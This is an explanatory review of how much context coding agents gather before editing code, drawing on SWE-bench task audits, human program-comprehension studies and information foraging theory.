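# Do coding agents gather enough context before they act?

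## What does it mean to know enough before editing code?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by itself. It searches the files, reads some of them, changes some, and runs tests, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. An agent that looks at too little of the code may fix the wrong thing or break something it never saw, but looking at everything spends time and money on irrelevant code. Human programmers face the same choice, but they usually leave no record of it. Agents do, so researchers can study how much an agent learned before its first change and whether that was enough.

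A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, illustrates the problem. Django's floatformat filter rounds numbers for display. Zíma (2022), in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*, reported that the filter corrupted exact decimals. Given 42.12345678901234567890 and set to show twenty places, it printed 42.12345678901234400000, because the code converted the exact number into a floating-point one, which holds about seventeen digits at most. The bug, which takes one line to fix, later became django-15863, one of 500 tasks in a test set for coding agents called SWE-bench Verified.

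*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a comparison of 19 agents, describes two attempts at the same task. Both models worked in the same harness, the software that supplies a model with its tools, instructions and limits. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 also found the right file, but it then edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's test suite and failed.

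The pair illustrates the question but doesn't settle it, because the models differed so much in ability. Across all 500 tasks in that same harness, Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 66.6% and GPT-4 resolved 22.6%. A syntax error is also a mistake in the Python itself, which reading more of Django probably wouldn't have prevented. And Zíma's report had named the faulty conversion, so neither model had to search much to find it.

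### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the cycle. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The recorded sequence of actions and results in one run is called a trajectory, and most of what researchers know about how agents explore comes from reading trajectories.

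Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Suppose the error points to one function. The search may find the file that defines it and a dozen others that call it. The agent could suggest a change after reading only the definition, but reading the callers would show whether the change works for them. The bare loop doesn't require the model to read the callers. After any result, the model can search again, make an edit, or end the run.

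A file that an agent read at step 5 may no longer be in its prompt, word for word, at step 50. The prompt grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code also condenses its conversations, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

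### How issue-fixing benchmarks work

Most studies of agents score them on tasks like those in SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

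The agent receives the issue report, which averages 195 words, and the codebase from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The developers' own fix, known as the reference fix, changed about 33 lines in one or two files. The agent has to work out an equivalent fix from the report without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that existing behaviour still works. A submission passes only if every test passes, and the agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it passes.

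The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI built a subset called SWE-bench Verified by having engineers screen out faulty tasks. By February 2026, the top score on this subset was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score that month and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some reference fixes or task descriptions from memory because their training data included them.

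OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, then audited that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. A resolve rate is still useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, but it is indirect evidence of whether an agent gathered enough context.

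### Opened, understood, used, and clearly asked

"Did the agent know enough?" combines four separate questions: did the agent open the code it needed, did it understand that code, did it use that code in the fix, and was the task clear from the start?

Whether the agent opened the necessary code is the easiest thing to check, because the trajectory lists every file and line range it viewed. Someone still has to judge which code a correct fix required.

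Understanding leaves no such trace, so researchers have to infer it from what the agent did next. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each needed only a small change to a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one of these tasks, matplotlib-23476, a plotting library doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and then saves the doubled value with the figure, so each save and reload doubles it again. The three-line reference fix restores the original value before saving. The agent worked out that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to stop the doubling itself by editing four files of display code. It had opened what it needed but drawn the wrong conclusion about where the fault was. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to this kind of architectural misjudgement.

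An agent can also see the needed code and then fail to use it. In another of the 12 tasks, the agent found a correct fix partway through and abandoned it. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark in which developers marked the needed code for 1,136 tasks, measures this loss more broadly. Its harness records what each agent inspects and has the agent declare, before submitting, which code it considers essential. The drop in usage between inspection and final fix was 0.179 for GPT-5 and 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.431 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.435 for Devstral 2. These models date from 2025, and a declaration is only the agent's own account of what mattered. Still, the loss for Gemini and Devstral is too large to ignore, and more searching alone would not fix it.

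A task can remain unclear no matter how much code the agent reads. In pylint-4551, the hidden tests import a new function named get_annotation, which the issue report never mentions, so an agent could read every line of the repository and still fail. In sympy-18199, the report describes one fault in a function, but the tests check fixes for three. Both examples come from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks had tests that required unstated implementation details and 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description. A human developer given such a report could ask a colleague what was wanted, but the benchmark gives the agent no one to ask.

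### What makes an edit premature

An edit is premature if the agent could, with reasonable effort, have first learned something that would have improved the edit. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it can't be observed directly in a trajectory. The number of steps before an edit is an unreliable guide, since an agent may know enough at step 2 if the issue report names the faulty line, and too little at step 60 if it spent the first 59 in the wrong directory.

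"Reasonable cost" has to include the effort of working out where to look. Otherwise every bug seems avoidable in hindsight, because someone could always have tried the one input that breaks the code.

A failed fix therefore does not prove that the agent edited too early. GPT-4's syntax errors on the floatformat task suggest that it had trouble writing code. The matplotlib agent had the right file open but misjudged it. The name get_annotation did not yet exist anywhere in the pylint codebase, so more exploration would not have found it.

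A fix can pass the tests even when the agent gathered too little context. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task django-11276, which changes the format of the text that a function called escape() returns. A second function, urlize(), reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so the reference fix updates both. An agent called Trae updated only escape(), so urlize() still handled the old format. The fix passed because the developers' tests checked only the output of escape(). Trae does seem to have gathered too little context here, since urlize() was in the repository and checking what else handled the escaped text would have taken a search or two.

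A model may also pass the tests by relying on memory. While working on django-14725, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called edit_only from Django's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not clearly ask for it. A short trajectory that ends in a pass could therefore mean that the model investigated efficiently or that it hardly investigated at all.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) audited 877 test-passing fixes from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the available developer tests, not just those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 of the fixes (about 8%) were incorrect. Newly generated tests flagged 260 fixes that behaved differently from the reference on some input, though this doesn't necessarily make them wrong. People examined 77 of the flagged fixes and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide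 about the other 51. Li and colleagues cite 29.6% as the share of passing fixes that are wrong. That matches 260 out of 877, so the figure appears to count every undecided case as a mistake. Even the 8% includes both agents that looked at too little and agents that reasoned badly about what they had seen.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), another attempt to strengthen these tests, treats passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct fix. OpenAI's audits suggest that correct fixes can fail those tests.

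### What "safely" adds

An agent might know enough to make the reported symptom disappear but not enough to edit safely. For example, it may not know what other code depends on the code it is editing, as urlize() depended on escape(). Reading escape() alone gives little sign of that dependency. Much of the code that depends on a library such as Django is also in other people's projects, so searching the library's repository won't find it.

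An edit can also break behaviour that no test covers, as the fix for the floatformat bug did. Django accepted that fix in October 2022. In January 2023, Lahuta reported a crash in *floatformat() crashes on "0.00"*, and a Django developer traced it to the fix. A month later, Issaris (2023), in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, traced a second crash to the same change and worked through the arithmetic. The filter sets the number of digits it will keep to |p| + u + 1, where p is the number of decimal places requested and u is the number of stored digits plus the exponent. Python stores 0.0000 as the single digit 0 with exponent −4, so u is −3. With two decimal places requested, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, but Python's decimal arithmetic requires at least 1.

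Django's developers marked both crashes as release blockers. The accepted change is also the reference fix for django-15863, so an agent that reproduced it exactly would pass the benchmark and introduce the crash. Whether the developers' edit was premature depends on how obvious it was to test a zero with trailing zeros, and this may not have been obvious before the first report.

Such gaps are common in SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues made small changes to the reference fixes that altered their behaviour, and for 77% of the tasks at least one altered version still passed every test. When they added 1,014 new tests across 211 tasks, the resolve rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The fall is much smaller than 77% because agents do not always make the mistakes that the original tests would miss.

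An agent ought to know more before it takes an action that can't be undone. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on databases, outside services or live deployments. A wrong edit to a source file does little harm if someone notices it in time, and making a trial change and running the tests can be a quick way to learn. An agent can't try out a command that deletes customer records in this way. Exploration can also do harm, because an unfamiliar script that an agent runs just to see what it does may write to a live database.

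## How much do human developers read before they change code?

### Systematic and as-needed reading

In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) analysed videos of experienced programmers extending a personnel database and saw two strategies. Systematic programmers traced how data moved through the program until they understood its overall behaviour, and only then changed it. As-needed programmers tried to understand as little code as possible before starting the change. (Later researchers usually cite this paper under the name of a co-author, David Littman.)

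The systematic programmers changed the program successfully more often. *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems* (Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, 2007) reports that Littman's group argued that studying the whole program helps people notice how its separate parts affect each other. But the program in that study had only about 200 lines, few enough to read in one sitting. Koenemann and Robertson objected in 1991 that nobody could work this way on a larger program. They asked expert programmers to modify a Pascal program of about 600 lines, and none tried to understand all of it. The experts looked for the code relevant to the change and ignored the rest. The codebases in SWE-bench are much larger than even that program.

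Karahasanović and colleagues tested the idea on a 3,600-line Java system for running a lending library. They asked 38 computer science students to remove every use of the ISBN book number and then add e-mail addresses for borrowers. The students decided for themselves how to begin. The researchers called students systematic if they first tried to get an overview by reading the documentation, reading the code or running the program, which is a looser standard than tracing the flow of data. Of the 22 systematic students, 73% got both changes right, compared with 50% of the 16 who started changing code straight away.

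The systematic group took only slightly longer overall, with a median of 112 minutes for both changes against 107 for the as-needed group. The systematic students were slower on the first change (53 minutes against 39) and faster on the second (59 against 70), as one would expect if their early reading helped them later. But the pattern of times differed between students who had to think aloud as they worked and those who didn't, so the researchers drew no conclusion about time.

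The difference in correctness, 16 of 22 students against 8 of 16, is also not statistically significant (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.15). Because the students chose their own strategy, the systematic readers may also have been more careful at everything else. Systematic reading did not prevent every mistake. One if-then-else statement handled searches by title, author and ISBN together, and 15 students, eight of them systematic readers, deleted too much or too little of it.

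### What effective developers did differently

In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004) gave five students or recent graduates the same amount of time to read code and compared how they used it. The program was jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of Java, and the task was to add a checkbox that turns off its automatic backups of open files. When one of the researchers made the change, it took about 65 lines in six files.

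Each developer received the names of two relevant classes (units of Java code) and had an hour to investigate, during which they could run jEdit but not change it. They then had two hours to make the change. The hardest part was finding propertiesChanged, the method where jEdit responds when a user alters a setting.

| Developer | Result | Notes made before editing | propertiesChanged |
|---|---|---|---|
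| 1 | Failed | Named three methods to change; changed four | Scrolled past it without reacting |
| 2 | Nearly ideal | Named every method later changed | Found it by following a reference |
| 3 | Ideal | Named all but one, which the developer later restored | Found it by following a reference |
| 4 | Worked, but of low quality | Named three methods; changed seven | Found it by following a reference |
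| 5 | Failed | Ten steps, but no method names | Never opened it |

Developers 2 and 3 finished in just over half of the two hours. While investigating, they looked at more methods than the two who failed. They mostly used keyword searches and cross-references, which lead from a piece of code to the places that use it. The two who failed scrolled and browsed more, kept returning to the same few methods, and tried to fit the whole change into one place.

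Developer 1 had propertiesChanged on the screen, with the word "Autosave" visible, but did not act on it. Robillard and colleagues compare this to inattention blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. They suggest that developers find relevant code only when they are searching for it. If so, a list of the files someone opened can greatly overstate what they learned.

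Robillard and colleagues describe the successful approach as methodical. Developers 2 and 3 asked specific questions, searched for the answers and wrote down what they found. Robillard and colleagues distinguish this from systematic reading, which means going through every line. They cite an earlier study of 20 programmers in which line-by-line readers made fewer errors, but that program had 250 lines of Fortran, and jEdit is too large to read that way in an hour.

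The study gives little evidence about how long to read, because all five developers had to spend the hour investigating. The researchers required this because they expected anyone who skipped it to fail. Five people are too few to show that method caused success. The two who failed were also the least experienced, and developer 4 searched much as the successful pair did but still produced a poor solution.

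### What developers look for

In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) objected to the ban on editing during the first hour because developers often edit code to understand it, for example by inserting a line that prints a value while the program runs. In their own study, developers could read, edit and test in any order.

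One study analysed screen recordings of ten developers working on a drawing program, which had about 500 lines of uncommented Java in nine files. The developers had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features, and arithmetic problems interrupted them about every three minutes. Excluding the interruptions, the developers spent about a fifth of their time reading code, a fifth editing it, a quarter searching and following connections between parts of the code, and a tenth testing.

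In 40 of 48 cases, a developer began a task with a text search for a name that seemed relevant. On average, 88% of a developer's searches led to nothing useful later in the task, and each developer spent about 25 minutes looking at irrelevant code. Names misled them, as on one bug where half of the developers first opened the file PencilPaint instead of the relevant one, PaintWindow.

The developers needed to find very little code. One of the new features, a slider for line thickness, required at least 12 lines of new or changed code. Ko and colleagues estimate that the developers treated an average of 33 lines as relevant, based on what they edited, followed up or looked up in documentation. That is about 7% of the program, and would fill less than one screen if the lines were adjacent.

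The order of reading and editing depended on the task. On the bug that the researchers plotted step by step, developers made few early edits, perhaps because there was little to change until they had found the cause. On the slider task, some developers edited early to add a declaration that they knew they needed from an earlier task. An early edit can therefore reflect what the developer learned before the task began.

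Sillito, Murphy and De Volder (2008), in *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task*, looked at the questions behind this searching. They studied newcomers making assigned changes to a medium-sized codebase, and industrial programmers making their own changes to code they had worked on before. The result was a catalogue of 44 kinds of question. jifengwu2k (2022), in *Paper Reading*, lists the four groups into which they fall:

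- Finding a focus point, such as where in the code a certain behaviour comes from.
- Expanding a focus point, such as what calls this method.
- Understanding a subgraph, meaning a set of connected pieces of code and how they work together.
- Questions over groups of subgraphs, such as how a change in one part would affect another.

A text search may answer a question from the first group. Questions in the last group are harder because the developer has to understand several parts of the program and how they relate. A developer could find the faulty line and read the code around it without asking what else the change would affect.

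### Avoiding comprehension at work

Developers in a laboratory have no colleagues to ask and won't have to maintain the code afterwards. Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?*, observed 28 professionals at seven companies in Germany and Spain. They watched each developer work for 45 minutes on a task the developer chose, then interviewed them about it for another 45. All but two already knew the program they were working on.

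Roehm and colleagues concluded that developers avoid trying to understand code where they can. Their main evidence is that 14 of the 28 developers copied existing code or documentation and adapted it. One developer needed to rebuild a feature from another version of the product. He pasted in large blocks of the old code, disabled all of it, and re-enabled methods one at a time as the compiler reported them missing. He stopped when there were no more warnings, without having tried to understand how each method worked.

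Another developer copied a piece of code because he did not know what else used the original and could not test every use. This was a sensible precaution, because changing the original might have broken something he had never seen, as the agent did with Django's escape(). But it left two versions of the code to maintain. Most of the developers who copied code said they did it to save effort, and only a few said they wanted to avoid understanding the code. The label "avoidance" is partly the researchers' interpretation.

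The same four researchers published a longer study in 2014, with Walid Maalej as first author. Hochstein (2015) reviews it in *On the Comprehension of Program Comprehension*. The researchers combined observations of 28 professional developers with an online survey, and again concluded that developers avoid comprehension whenever possible. The two papers are probably not independent evidence, since the researchers and the number of people observed are the same.

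Developers spend much of their working time trying to understand code. Xia and colleagues (2018) recorded what 78 professionals did on their computers over 3,148 working hours and classified about 58% of that time as program comprehension. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on it than junior ones. Fjeldstad and Hamlen (1979) estimated that comprehension took about half of the time spent on maintenance.

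These figures depend on what counts as comprehension. Xia and colleagues include activities such as reading tutorials in a web browser. In the study by Ko and colleagues, developers spent about a fifth of their time reading code, but roughly half if searching, following connections and consulting documentation are included. Neither figure separates reading done before the first edit from reading done after it, so a developer who edits immediately and then spends hours working out what went wrong would also score high on comprehension.

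### Told to fix or told to learn

The field studies don't show whether wanting to finish a task changes how a developer looks for information. *To Fix or to Learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) tested this in an experiment. It used the idea of production bias, which comes from John Carroll's research on how people learn to use software. Production bias is the tendency to see learning as a delay to the real work, and so to start before learning what would help.

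Eleven computer science students, with three to seven years of programming experience, each spent 30 minutes on the same bug in jEdit, which by this time had about 99,000 lines. The bug involved deleting text that the user had "folded", or collapsed out of view. The researchers randomly assigned six students to fix it and five to learn enough to help a programmer new to the team fix it. Both groups needed the same information and had to judge for themselves when they had enough. The learners could try a fix if they thought it would help them learn.

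The students talked aloud as they worked, then watched a recording of their screens and explained their choices. The researchers identified 81 moments at which a student chose between two or more places to look next. For each, they noted what the student wanted to know, where the student was choosing from, which clues the student was following, and whether the student later reported finding the answer.

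The researchers sorted the students' questions into the four categories from Sillito and colleagues. The two groups of students did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Both groups, for instance, searched for the text of the "delete lines" menu item. But with so few students, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Fixers and learners did differ in what they used to choose where to go next (p = 0.002). Fixers often used a stack trace, a list of the lines of code that led to an error, which took them straight to individual lines. Learners more often used the list of project files or search results, which show where code sits in the whole program. One fixer said he was in a hurry and wanted to do as little as possible of "that really high level architectural stuff". Both groups usually ended up in the code editor, the destination of 76% of all choices.

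Learners and fixers also followed different clues (p = 0.02). Learners used clues from the program's output in about 45% of their decisions, and fixers in 28%. For learners this usually meant running jEdit and watching the bug happen. Only one of the six fixers took clues from running the program, and the others relied on error listings and similar technical output. Fixers more often followed clues in the source code, about 21% of the time compared with 8% for learners.

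Finally, the researchers compared following the same kind of clue from one decision to the next with switching to a different kind. Most students in both groups mainly stuck with the same kind, and the groups' use of the two tactics did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). The learners found what they wanted in 4 of 9 switches but only 1 of 17 repeats (p = 0.019), though two students accounted for all four successful switches.

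According to the paper's conclusion, fixers also did better when they repeated the same kind of clue. They succeeded in 5 of 23 repeats and 1 of 12 switches, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Across both tactics, the fixers succeeded 6 times out of 35 and the learners 5 times out of 26. Neither group often found what it wanted, and telling students to learn did not make them noticeably better at finding it.

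"Success" here means a student reported finding the information, so it does not show who understood or fixed the bug. The experiment also did not compare how much code the two groups read before editing. Still, it suggests that people who have to deliver a fix tend to go straight to individual lines and pay less attention to what the program does when it runs. That is consistent with production bias, but Piorkowski and colleagues did not measure whether any student saw time spent learning as time lost.

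### How developers decide that they have read enough

Ko and colleagues describe developers as searching for relevant code, relating it to other code and collecting what they will need. Developers stop when they believe they have collected enough to write the change, and they start looking again if the change goes wrong. This description doesn't include a way for developers to check whether that belief is correct.

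Developers often rely on assumptions about the code. *Reducing Code Navigation Effort with Differential Code Coverage* (Sherwood and Murphy, 2008) found that professional programmers often made wrong assumptions about which code had run, and that this slowed them down. *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task in Pharo Language* (SPLASH, 2014), a follow-up to Sillito's study, looked at programmers using Pharo, a language in which code does not declare data types. It found that some of them made changes based on assumptions, and that both the missing type information and the practice of working from tests affected how careful they were to understand the code.

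Some developers relied on a mechanical signal to decide when to stop. The one who pasted in old code stopped when the compiler reported no more missing methods. Several of the students removing the ISBN number searched for "ISBN" and worked through the results, and they considered the documentation unnecessary because the names in the code were clear. Such signals are quick and easy to check, but limited. A compiler can report that a method is missing without showing whether the finished program does what the user wants, and a list of every line containing "ISBN" doesn't show what the surrounding if-then-else statement is for.

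A written plan may be a better check. Robillard and colleagues suggest that planning a change in detail helps developers judge whether they have investigated enough code. A developer who can't name the method that needs changing has a reason to keep looking. In their study, only the two developers with complete plans succeeded, but they may have been able to write complete plans because they already understood the program. A detailed plan can also be wrong. Developer 1 named three methods and changed all three, but still failed because propertiesChanged was not among them.

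Developers also use experience to limit what they read. Ten of the 28 professionals whom Roehm and colleagues observed used it to decide where to start and what to ignore, and eight explained that they began in a certain place because all their company's systems start there. Eighteen followed a cycle of identifying the problem, making a change and testing it, so they could use the test to check whether they had understood enough. A developer who knows the system and can quickly undo a mistake may have good reason to stop reading earlier than a newcomer.

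### How far these findings apply

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people seeing a program for the first time. Karahasanović and colleagues cite a study in which 30 professionals made several changes to the same program and gradually built a broad understanding of it. Someone who has maintained a codebase for years may therefore read very little before a particular change, because they did the reading during earlier ones. How much a newcomer reads in an hour is a poor guide to how much a maintainer needs to read.

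The samples were also small and, outside the field studies, mostly students. The laboratory tasks had time limits, which may have encouraged people to start editing early. The results on reading first point in the same direction across several decades and programming languages, but participants in the studies by Robillard and by Karahasanović chose how to read, so better programmers may simply be more likely to read methodically.

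Some of the difficulty came from tools that are now out of date. The developers in Ko's study used a 2004 version of the Eclipse code editor on small screens, and they spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of moving around the code. One developer searched a file for a name, found nothing and spent six minutes looking elsewhere. The name appeared several times in the original file, but the search had stopped at the end without going back to the beginning. Newer tools can prevent that kind of mistake, but developers would still go to the wrong file because of a misleading name such as PencilPaint.

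## What does information foraging theory say about when to stop looking?

The developers who opened PencilPaint instead of PaintWindow chose by file name because that was all they could see before opening a file. Information foraging theory tries to explain choices like this. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, adapted it from biologists' models of how animals look for food. Those models assume that animals have evolved to look for food in ways that bring in energy at a high rate. Pirolli and Card expected people to look for information in a similar way, getting as much useful information as they can for their time and effort.

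The theory's vocabulary comes from hunting. Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (2013), worked out what the terms mean for someone fixing a bug:

- The predator is the person searching.
- The prey is what that person needs to know, such as which code must change.
- A patch is a place that may hold prey, such as a file, a method or a list of search results. Programmers also use "patch" for a code change, so "region" is a clearer word for it.
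- A link is a way to get from one region to another, such as a click that opens a method's definition.
- A cue is something visible near a link that hints at where it leads, such as a name or a comment.
- Scent is the searcher's estimate, based on cues, of how likely a link is to lead to the prey.

Scent is the searcher's own interpretation of the cues on the screen. When developer 1 in the jEdit study scrolled past propertiesChanged, the word "Autosave" was visible, but the developer apparently got no scent from it.

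*A theory of how developers seek information* (Henley, 2021) describes three choices that a searcher always has: keep reading the current region, follow a link to another one, or change the surroundings to make searching easier, which foraging theorists call enrichment. A text search, for example, enriches the surroundings by creating a new region, the list of results. The best choice has the highest value per unit of cost, v/c. Searchers rarely know either number in advance, so the theory predicts that they will choose the highest E(v)/E(c), the expected value divided by the expected cost. If a file seems likely to yield four useful facts in two minutes of reading, and a search seems likely to yield three in one minute, the searcher should run the search.

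Foraging theory applies similar reasoning to the searcher's diet, meaning the kinds of information worth reading at all. Pirolli and Card rank items by profitability, the expected gain divided by the time it takes to handle the item. A searcher should include a less profitable kind only if its profitability is at least as high as the average rate of gain available from the better kinds. Otherwise the searcher should ignore it, however often it turns up, as people do with junk mail. A developer who learns two useful facts a minute from source files should skip logs that yield one fact a minute, even if there are thousands of them.

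### When to leave a region

Suppose that a searcher spends time b getting to a region and then learns g(t) useful facts by staying there for time t. If all regions are alike, the searcher's overall rate of learning is

R(t) = g(t) / (b + t).

Usually the most useful facts come early and later reading adds less. To find the best time to leave, set the derivative of R(t) to zero. This gives g′(t)(b + t) − g(t) = 0, or

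g′(t) = g(t) / (b + t).

The left side is how fast the searcher is learning at that moment, and the right side is the overall rate, including travel time. The searcher should therefore leave when the current rate falls to the best achievable overall rate. This is the simplest case of the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. If regions differ, the searcher should leave each one when its current rate falls to the long-run average across all of them.

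Suppose successive reads in a module yield 5, 3, 2 and 1 useful facts, and moving to a new module takes as much effort as 2 reads.

| Reads in the module | New facts | Total facts | Total cost, with the move | Facts per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 1.83 |

The best achievable rate is 2 facts per read. The third read yields exactly 2, so taking it doesn't change the rate. The fourth would yield only 1. The searcher should therefore leave after the second or third read.

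When to leave depends on how long it takes to move. If a move took as long as 8 reads, the searcher should make all four reads before leaving, but if moving took no time, it should leave after the first. A coding agent can usually open any file with a single command, so if other modules are equally promising, reading a little of each is better under the theorem.

The rule also depends on diminishing returns. Pirolli and Card showed why with Scatter/Gather, a program that grouped documents into clusters and listed the titles in each cluster in no useful order. Searchers therefore found relevant titles at a steady rate and had no reason to leave a worthwhile cluster partway through. Sorting the titles by relevance would put most of the relevant ones near the top, so searchers could leave sooner and learn faster overall. The code editor in the study by Lawrance and colleagues listed search results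 alphabetically by class, so programmers could not judge a result by its place in the list.

### What a searcher would have to know

*Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists the assumptions behind the biological model. The forager comes across regions at random, one after another. It recognises each type of region on arrival and already knows how quickly that type yields food and how often it occurs. It does not use information it picks up while foraging. Programmers use such information all the time, since reading one file often shows them which to open next.

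Eliassen (2009) asks how a forager could know the average rate for its whole habitat, or even measure its own rate when food turns up unpredictably. Developers have the same problem when debugging, since they may read three files in a module without learning anything and then find the cause of the bug in the fourth. A developer who left the module after the first unhelpful file would never find it.

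A forager can approximate the average by keeping a running tally of past rewards. Zalabak (2026) notes that this doesn't require simulating what future choices would bring. That makes the method simple to apply, but it ignores programmers' ability to anticipate what they will find. Even if the last few files they read were useless, they can often predict that a function's callers will show how the rest of the program depends on that function.

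### Predicting where programmers look

To test the theory on code, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues built PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent), a model described in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers* (2008). PFIS first maps every link that a programmer could follow with one click, such as from a method call to its definition. It then compares the words around each link with those in the bug report. It splits compound names, so that getSafeXMLFeedURL becomes "get safe xml feed url", and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere in the code. PFIS uses the resulting similarity score as its estimate of scent.

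PFIS turns these scores into probabilities. If a method has two links with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, three quarters of the simulated programmers take the first link and a quarter take the second. The simulated programmers start where the real ones did and follow links for 100 rounds. In symbols, each round computes

A(t) = α · PS · A(t − 1) + E.

Here A(t) is the activity at each place in the code after t rounds, PS holds the link probabilities, and E marks the starting places. The number α allows for programmers who stop following links. Lawrance and colleagues set it to 1, so their simulated programmers never stop.

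The researchers compared the predictions with recordings of professional programmers at IBM working on RSSOwl, a news reader with about 80,000 lines of Java in 193 class files. The programmers had an hour for each of two open issues. One was a bug that garbled special characters in headlines, and the other was a request for a feature to remove old news items.

PFIS's predictions had an average rank correlation with each programmer's visits to classes of 0.278 for the bug and 0.167 for the missing feature. (A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The combined visits of all the other programmers predicted each programmer's visits only slightly better, at 0.328 and 0.212, so the low correlations partly reflect differences between the programmers.

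PFIS also predicted 42 of the 61 moves between classes (69%) that programmers made more than once while working on the bug, but only 33 of 103 (32%) for the missing feature. A version that used the links but ignored the words tracked these moves about equally well. On the bug, its correlation was 0.477, compared with 0.46 for PFIS. The structure of the code may therefore explain much of PFIS's success in predicting individual moves, with the words adding little.

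The 2013 paper analysed ten of the programmers in more detail, this time testing how highly PFIS ranked the class that a programmer opened next. On the bug, PFIS ranked that class an average of 22 places higher than a simple comparison between the bug report and the text of each class did, but on the missing feature it ranked the class 15 places lower. The researchers suspect that different kinds of task need different versions of the model. A bug report usually describes a symptom that existing code produces, whereas a feature request describes something the code doesn't do yet. One programmer had a specific explanation of the bug in under two minutes, but two others took 23 and 29 minutes to form a concrete idea of how to add the feature.

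While thinking aloud, all ten programmers talked about scent more often than hypotheses, and on average about four times as often. Lawrance and colleagues take this as support for modelling navigation without modelling a programmer's theories about the bug. They acknowledge that people may find it easier to say "GetTitle, there we go!" than to state a hypothesis.

Programmers kept following scent after they started editing. In three of the four sessions that the researchers watched especially closely, the programmer spent far more time working on the fix than on everything else combined, and kept looking for information while doing so. One programmer wrote new code for about 15 minutes, then decided that the approach was wrong and removed most of the code.

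The programmers also returned to code they had already left. On the missing feature, they took 54 routes between classes more than three times, and half of these involved going back to the previous class or cycling between two classes. A region can become useful again when the searcher learns something elsewhere. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduced PFIS2, a version of the model that allows for changing goals. Over seven months, it predicted programmers' daily navigation well. Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Reactive Information Foraging*, used similar models to recommend code to programmers and found evidence that the programmers' goals changed quickly and often.

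These studies predict where programmers go, which may not be where they should go. Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues addressed this in *Can information foraging pick the fix?* (2008) by comparing more than 200 bug reports and feature requests with the files that developers eventually changed. Word similarity between the reports and the files narrowed down the right files quite well. It therefore seems useful for starting a search, but this doesn't show when to stop.

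### How often developers misjudge value and cost

Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*, studied what nine professional developers searched for while debugging. The developers spent half their time foraging, and 58% of that foraging followed recognisable patterns of goals, most of which earlier research had not described. They relied on enrichment more than the researchers expected. Their strategies varied with the kind of information they wanted, so a single reading rate for the whole task would hide those differences.

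The value-per-cost rule depends on accurate estimates of value and cost. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) compared what developers expected from their navigation choices with what they got. More than half of the choices produced less value than expected, and nearly 40% cost more.

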